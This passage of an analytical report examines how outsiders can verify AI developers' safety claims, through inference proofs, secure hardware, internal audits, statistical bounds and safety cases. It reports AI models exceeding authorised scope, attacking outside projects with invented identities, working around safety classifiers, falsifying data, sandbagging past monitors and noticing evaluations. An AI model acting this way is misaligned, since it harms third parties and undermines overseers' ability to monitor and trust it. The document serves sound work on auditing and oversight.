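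Other systems save money by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the model's internal activity and later reveals small parts of it. For one model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older full-proof system took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The method provides less certainty than a full proof because it relies on different models having measurably different internal activity.

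*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the computation and leaves the developer's normal software unchanged. At the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which would alter most of the computation. They suit an absence claim poorly, because a command that deletes a folder may be a dozen tokens in a session of thousands. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work and would still let a developer alter one command.

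Proofs of this kind don't show that the developer chose representative prompts or submitted every session. If the agent deleted files in 30 sessions, the developer could leave them out and supply valid proofs for the rest, so the assessor still needs a list of prompts and seeds fixed in advance.

### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that shields a program from the rest of the machine, including its operator, and signs a certificate identifying the code it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses one to run safety benchmarks. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and dataset. The auditor then sends these to the secure machine, and the developer sends its model weights, all encrypted so that neither sees the other's files. The machine runs the test and publishes the score with a certificate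 that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the code and the data.

Because the auditor supplies the test, the developer can't train the model on it beforehand or quietly drop bad results. Users can also get a certificate that the replies they receive came from the tested model. Participants in a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* gave considerable attention to this use, because test results may no longer apply once a developer modifies the model.

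Running a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The prototype cost more mainly because its secure machine had no GPU. Newer hardware removes most of this cost. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's secure GPUs, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model.

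Secure hardware therefore takes far less computation than cryptographic proof, but the assessor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping among the things that could fail. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that recent designs trade resistance to physical attack for speed. This matters because a developer may own the machines or have access to them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, which makes a false result harder to produce but gives attackers more places to steal the weights from.

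A certificate also can't make a small test more informative. In the prototype, an automated classifier labeled 2.4% of the model's replies to 500 prompts from one benchmark as toxic. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.2% to 4.2%, whether or not the test ran in secure hardware. If the classifier misses a kind of toxic reply, the certified rate will be too low.

### Assessors inside the company

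An assessor who works inside the company can check whether the record is complete by comparing it with other sources. If the results database lists 3 million sessions but the system that schedules computing jobs shows 3.1 million, the assessor can ask what happened to the other 100,000. Bills for computing time and logs of network traffic provide further counts. A dishonest developer could alter all of these records, but it would have to keep them consistent. A developer that had merely overlooked some sessions would have no reason to alter any of them.

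The company's logs also contain real inputs, and since the sessions have already taken place, the assessor only has to judge them. If none shows a failure, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate applies to the users the sessions came from, without any assumption about an input generator.

When failures are rare, even an assessor with full access has to examine nearly everything. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins left about 472 million transcripts unread after an automated scan. If an assessor drew 3,000 of those at random and found no break-in, the 95% upper bound on the number containing one would still be about 472,000. The assessor would do better to search all the transcripts again with a different method.

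Two separate searches can also be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the company finds 20 incidents and the assessor finds 15, with ten in common. The assessor has found half of the company's incidents, so if the searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of about 30. The two searches together found 25, so they missed about five. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely if both use similar models as judges.

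This arrangement moves the public's trust from the developer to the assessor. Logs of real use contain private conversations and trade secrets, so only a few people can see them, and the developer decides whom to admit and what they may publish. But a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware can be open to any number of checkers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors can compare such certificates with the fingerprints of published code, using public logs of what ran on a given day.

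A developer could extend this kind of public log to its users' sessions without revealing their contents. The developer would publish a fingerprint of each day's log and give every user a signed receipt for each session. A user whose files had disappeared could then ask the developer to show that the session was in the log. If the session was missing, the receipt would prove that the log was incomplete.

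## Which safety claims an outside assessment can confirm

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Each company published a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Together, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card contain most of the kinds of claim that outsiders might want to check. The table shows how far an outsider could check these claims with ordinary access, meaning a customer account and whatever the developer has published.

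| Claim | Recent example | Evidence it needs | With ordinary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | OpenAI: Astra "developed a working exploit chain that achieved unsandboxed code execution" | One working exploit, and a transcript showing who found it | Can confirm once the exploit and transcript are public |
| A safeguard can be bypassed | OpenAI: its searches "identified additional jailbreaks that elicited exploit-development assistance" | One prompt that works, and the reply | Can confirm until the developer blocks the prompt |
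| A safeguard blocks a stated share of attempts | OpenAI: Astra "refused 82.9% of requests that SecureBio designated for refusal" | A few hundred attempts from a stated set | Can confirm or refute for that set, but not for attackers in general |
| The model lacks a capability | Anthropic: "Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Failure by a wide margin despite strong elicitation | Can refute in principle, otherwise can only review the argument |
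| Harmful actions occur below a stated rate in deployment | Anthropic: "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | Counts of harmful actions and of all completions, and the share the judge misses | Can only review the argument |
| The model has no hidden goals | Anthropic: "rather than pursuing any independent goal" | No agreed test exists | Can only review the argument, though a witness can weaken it |

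The first example is an attack on a web browser. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own code outside the browser's sandbox, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to do the same on the official release. Anyone who has the exploit can run it without access to Astra. So far, OpenAI has shared the details only with the browser's maintainers, in case some systems are still unpatched.

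SecureBio, the outside evaluator in the third example, chose the requests itself, so it could directly measure the share that Astra refused. It also found that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. A member of the public who tried to repeat the test might lose their account partway through, because OpenAI suspends or bans some users who keep asking for dangerous help. Even a confirmed percentage depends on how the tester counts attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, estimated that attackers who hid instructions in web pages or files would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of test scenarios within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and a developer could truthfully report that the model resists 99.4% of attacks.

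CB-2 is Anthropic's label for a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an invented pathogen. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. On its own, this suggests that the model can replace some expertise. Anthropic based its conclusion instead on the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Outsiders can judge those reasons, but they can't easily repeat the tests. The public version, Fable 5.1, blocks much of the relevant biology, so an outsider who gets no useful help may learn only that the safeguards work.

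The 0.01% figure covers cases inside Anthropic where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks turned off. Only Anthropic can count these cases. The figure is a rate per completion (a single output from the model), so the rate per session could be much higher.

Anthropic's remark about independent goals describes only those cases, which its staff judged to be attempts to finish the user's task. No run could prove the general claim that a model has no hidden goals. A single bad run would not refute it either, since people can disagree about why the model acted that way.

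### Refutation by outsiders

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test in which Astra faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Astra went beyond the authorized target in "0% of cases", compared with 48% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute also put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In some of the attacks, it invented identities and built trust with useful contributions so that developers would accept malicious code.

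Either result refutes the claim that Astra never exceeds its authorized scope, at least in simulations, but doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0%, which concerns two planted targets in one kind of test. The institute also needed a fairly large sample to find the rarer behavior. If the true rate with the stricter instructions is 0.4%, an assessor who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 67% chance of missing it.

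How strongly one observed attack counts against a claimed rate of "less than one in a million" depends on how many runs the outsider searched to find it. If Astra attacked outside projects in one in a million runs of this exercise, the chance of seeing at least one attack in 500 runs would be 0.05%, so one attack would be strong evidence against that rate. One attack in ten million real sessions would be consistent with it. But developers usually state such rates for ordinary use, and the institute designed its exercise to bring the behavior out. OpenAI could therefore accept all these results and still maintain that fewer than one in a million ordinary sessions end in an attack.

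The result has another weakness as evidence about real use, because other models simulated all of the tools and Astra often flagged that the environment might be fake, sometimes after detecting real errors in it. The institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. It points out that models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so calling an environment fake is not a reliable sign that a model would behave better outside a test.

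Outsiders' negative findings need the same caution as developers'. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra without internet access and observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts allowed web access and saw Astra break into a hardened operating system as well as the browser. Both reports can be true, since the two groups may have used different targets and standards of hardening. But it would have been wrong to conclude from Irregular's result that Astra can't defeat hardened software.

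### The lopsided record

An outside assessor can confirm that a danger exists with one example, but can't do enough runs to confirm that it is very rare. Confirmed findings are therefore mostly of dangers. In the Astra card, the AI Security Institute documented attacks on outside projects, and Irregular reported that Astra had solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. During testing of Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

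The main reassuring figure about Astra's everyday behavior came from OpenAI. In a simulation based on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't have the tasks or the monitor.

A list of confirmed dangers can grow because models are getting worse, because they are more capable, or because more people are testing them. Its length is therefore a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Each outside finding may still be sound, and the length of the list is no reason to discount it. Developers' reports are also biased, because developers choose much of what to publish, and the public often learns of an outsider's results through the developer's system card.

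Outsiders can confirm some improvements in safety if the old failure rate was high. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. An outsider could have seen most of that improvement with 100 runs of each model.

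Apollo also ran 20,000 sessions in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, that supports an upper limit of about one in 6,700 on the falsification rate for this task. Apollo was able to collect this many runs in three days because OpenAI gave it high-volume access for two of them. But Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

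### "Not found" and "shown to be rare"

The AI Security Institute reports what its tests did not find without claiming that the behavior is absent. In one evaluation, it "found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research", but it added that its tests covered few behaviors and that models may act differently outside simulations. It also tested abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It did not set an upper limit on how often Astra might sabotage research, and readers cannot calculate one because the published summary omits the number of runs. For the attacks on outside projects, the institute reported both the number of attacks and the number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate and its uncertainty.

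The Singapore Consensus is similarly cautious about ruling capabilities out. Company findings can be more definite. Anthropic, for example, found that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the CB-2 threshold, which is a judgment about what the model can do and is not based on a measured rate. The finding also matters for compliance, because Anthropic uses its CB-2 definition in the framework it wrote to comply with California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

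OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had "not seen evidence" that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The body of the system card goes further and concludes that Astra probably lacks this ability. In the test behind that conclusion, Astra had to secretly solve a math problem while doing a software job and hide the answer in its code. The problems were hard enough that Astra needed to reason in writing, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. This is good evidence that Astra could not hide such work from that monitor when asked, but weaker evidence about other kinds of reasoning or what Astra could do with better elicitation. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls the claim of inability unjustified.

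On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's limitations for its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. It explained that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

Words such as "low" are harder still to check. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had mistakenly called the alignment risk "low" when a later section called it "very low". In September it raised its assessment to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behavior in hacking tests. The summary attaches no number to either phrase, so an outsider could not have used test results to tell which was right.

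### Rewriting an absence claim

To make an absence claim checkable, a developer has to state which uses the claim covers, the highest failure rate it allows, the confidence level, how testers tried to elicit the behavior, and when the claim expires. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties safety arguments to a deployment window, after which regulators would have to reassess the system. During that time, users may find new ways around safeguards, and developers may change the model or its tools.

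OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, which used its Deployment Simulation method, provides a claim to rewrite. A monitor graded the turn Astra produced for each task from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the behavior seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI wrote that "we have not observed GPT-6 Astra taking actions that fall into this category." With no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000. A checkable version would read:

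> OpenAI's monitor gives GPT-6 Astra's next turn a severity-4 flag in fewer than one in 18,000 coding tasks, with 95% confidence, when the tasks are sampled from OpenAI employees' work in the same way as these 54,218 and nobody tries to provoke misbehavior. The claim covers the model, system prompt and tools used in the test, and expires when any of these changes or on March 3, 2027, whichever comes first.

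OpenAI has set no such expiry date, and six months is only an example. The new version is longer and less reassuring, but an assessor with access to fresh tasks could test it. In 10,000 new tasks, a model exactly at the limit would receive at least one flag about 43% of the time, so a single flag would prove little. It would receive three or more only about 2% of the time, so three flags would be good evidence that the claim is false. An outsider with ordinary access still can't run this check, because the tasks are private. OpenAI could make a similar claim about a public set of coding tasks. Anyone could test that claim, but it would be less informative about real use.

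The rewritten claim is about flags, so it doesn't cover plans that the monitor misses. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a coding benchmark without being caught, and the first layer of its production monitor detected only 2.1% of the cases. If the monitor in the simulation missed severity-4 behavior as often, the bound on the behavior itself would rise from one in 18,000 to about one in 380. That figure is pessimistic because nobody told Astra to hide anything in the simulation. But the monitor's performance against deliberate evasion still matters, because a claim about hidden goals is partly about a model that would hide them. The rewritten claim also doesn't cover a model that waits for an opportunity none of the tasks offered.

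### The burden of proof

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, and that outside experts should review them. A developer that cites a model's failure at test tasks as evidence of safety assumes that its evaluators thought of every important threat, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If the developer also makes predictions about future models, it assumes that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. Barnett and Thiergart want development of a high-risk system to stop if the justification is inadequate.

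A good objection to requiring proof that a model will never cause harm is that nobody can provide it, so a regulator would have to reject every model, however safe. The objection is weaker against *Declare and Justify*, which requires only that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for models acting on their own. Applied strictly today, their rule could halt work on any model that poses a serious danger of this kind. People who consider the danger grave may think that is the right result. Others will object that a rule no developer can satisfy gives developers no credit for making one model safer than another.

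A safety case sets a standard that a developer could meet. Clymer and colleagues define it as a structured argument that a system's probability of causing a catastrophe in a particular setting during the deployment window is below some acceptable limit, such as 0.1%. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it behaves well even when it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. For an argument from inability, Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on the task and showing that it still fails by a wide margin.

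Several moderately strong arguments can together make a sufficient one. Suppose a developer has three arguments, any one of which would be enough if it held, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if all three assume that the model was not hiding its abilities during tests, and there is a 5% chance that it was, the combined chance of error is at least 5%, no matter how many more arguments with the same assumption are added. Reviewers should therefore look for shared assumptions before they count the arguments.

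*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways a developer can use tests to support a conclusion of low risk. The developer can show that a new model is less capable than one already judged safe, that it leaves some necessary step of an attack too difficult, or that it gives people little help in a simulation of the whole attack. Each can provide evidence, but the first carries over any mistake in the earlier judgment, and the second fails if an attacker can avoid the difficult step.

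Companies have often left out the reasoning that links their results to their conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous biological abilities. Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

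Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 for METR, although Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another such test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one.

One reader partly defended Anthropic in the comments. The reader argued that high thresholds were reasonable because tests leave out the long-term memory and continual learning that real work requires, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. If so, a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it provides little support for a claim of safety either. The reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning.

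OpenAI addresses some of these complaints in the Astra card. For several biology tests, it gives a threshold based on expert performance. It also reports scores that count every refusal as a success, so that safety training can't make the model look less capable than it is. On one 60-question test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. An absence claim is more convincing if the developer counts doubtful cases as evidence against it. The adjusted score contributed to OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as having high biological capability.

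Developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of causing some kinds of harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that such arguments would fail within a year. OpenAI now places Astra in its highest category for hacking ability, so its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards that block misuse and on Astra not attacking systems on its own initiative. These are claims about how often the safeguards and the model fail, which are the hardest kind for outsiders to confirm.

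Outsiders can still examine the argument. Anthropic (2025) included a review by METR when it published its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research center at the Norwegian institute Simula, is narrower. It compares how transparent and verifiable three companies' system cards are, without testing the models.

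Clymer and colleagues recommend a more adversarial role for outsiders, in which independent experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, and regulators weigh it against the developer's safety case. The idea draws on an inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft, which found that people reviewing a safety case can overlook what its writers left out. A risk case suits outsiders because they don't have to establish a failure rate. If a developer's argument assumes that its model can't do something, outsiders can refute that assumption with one recorded run in which the model does it.
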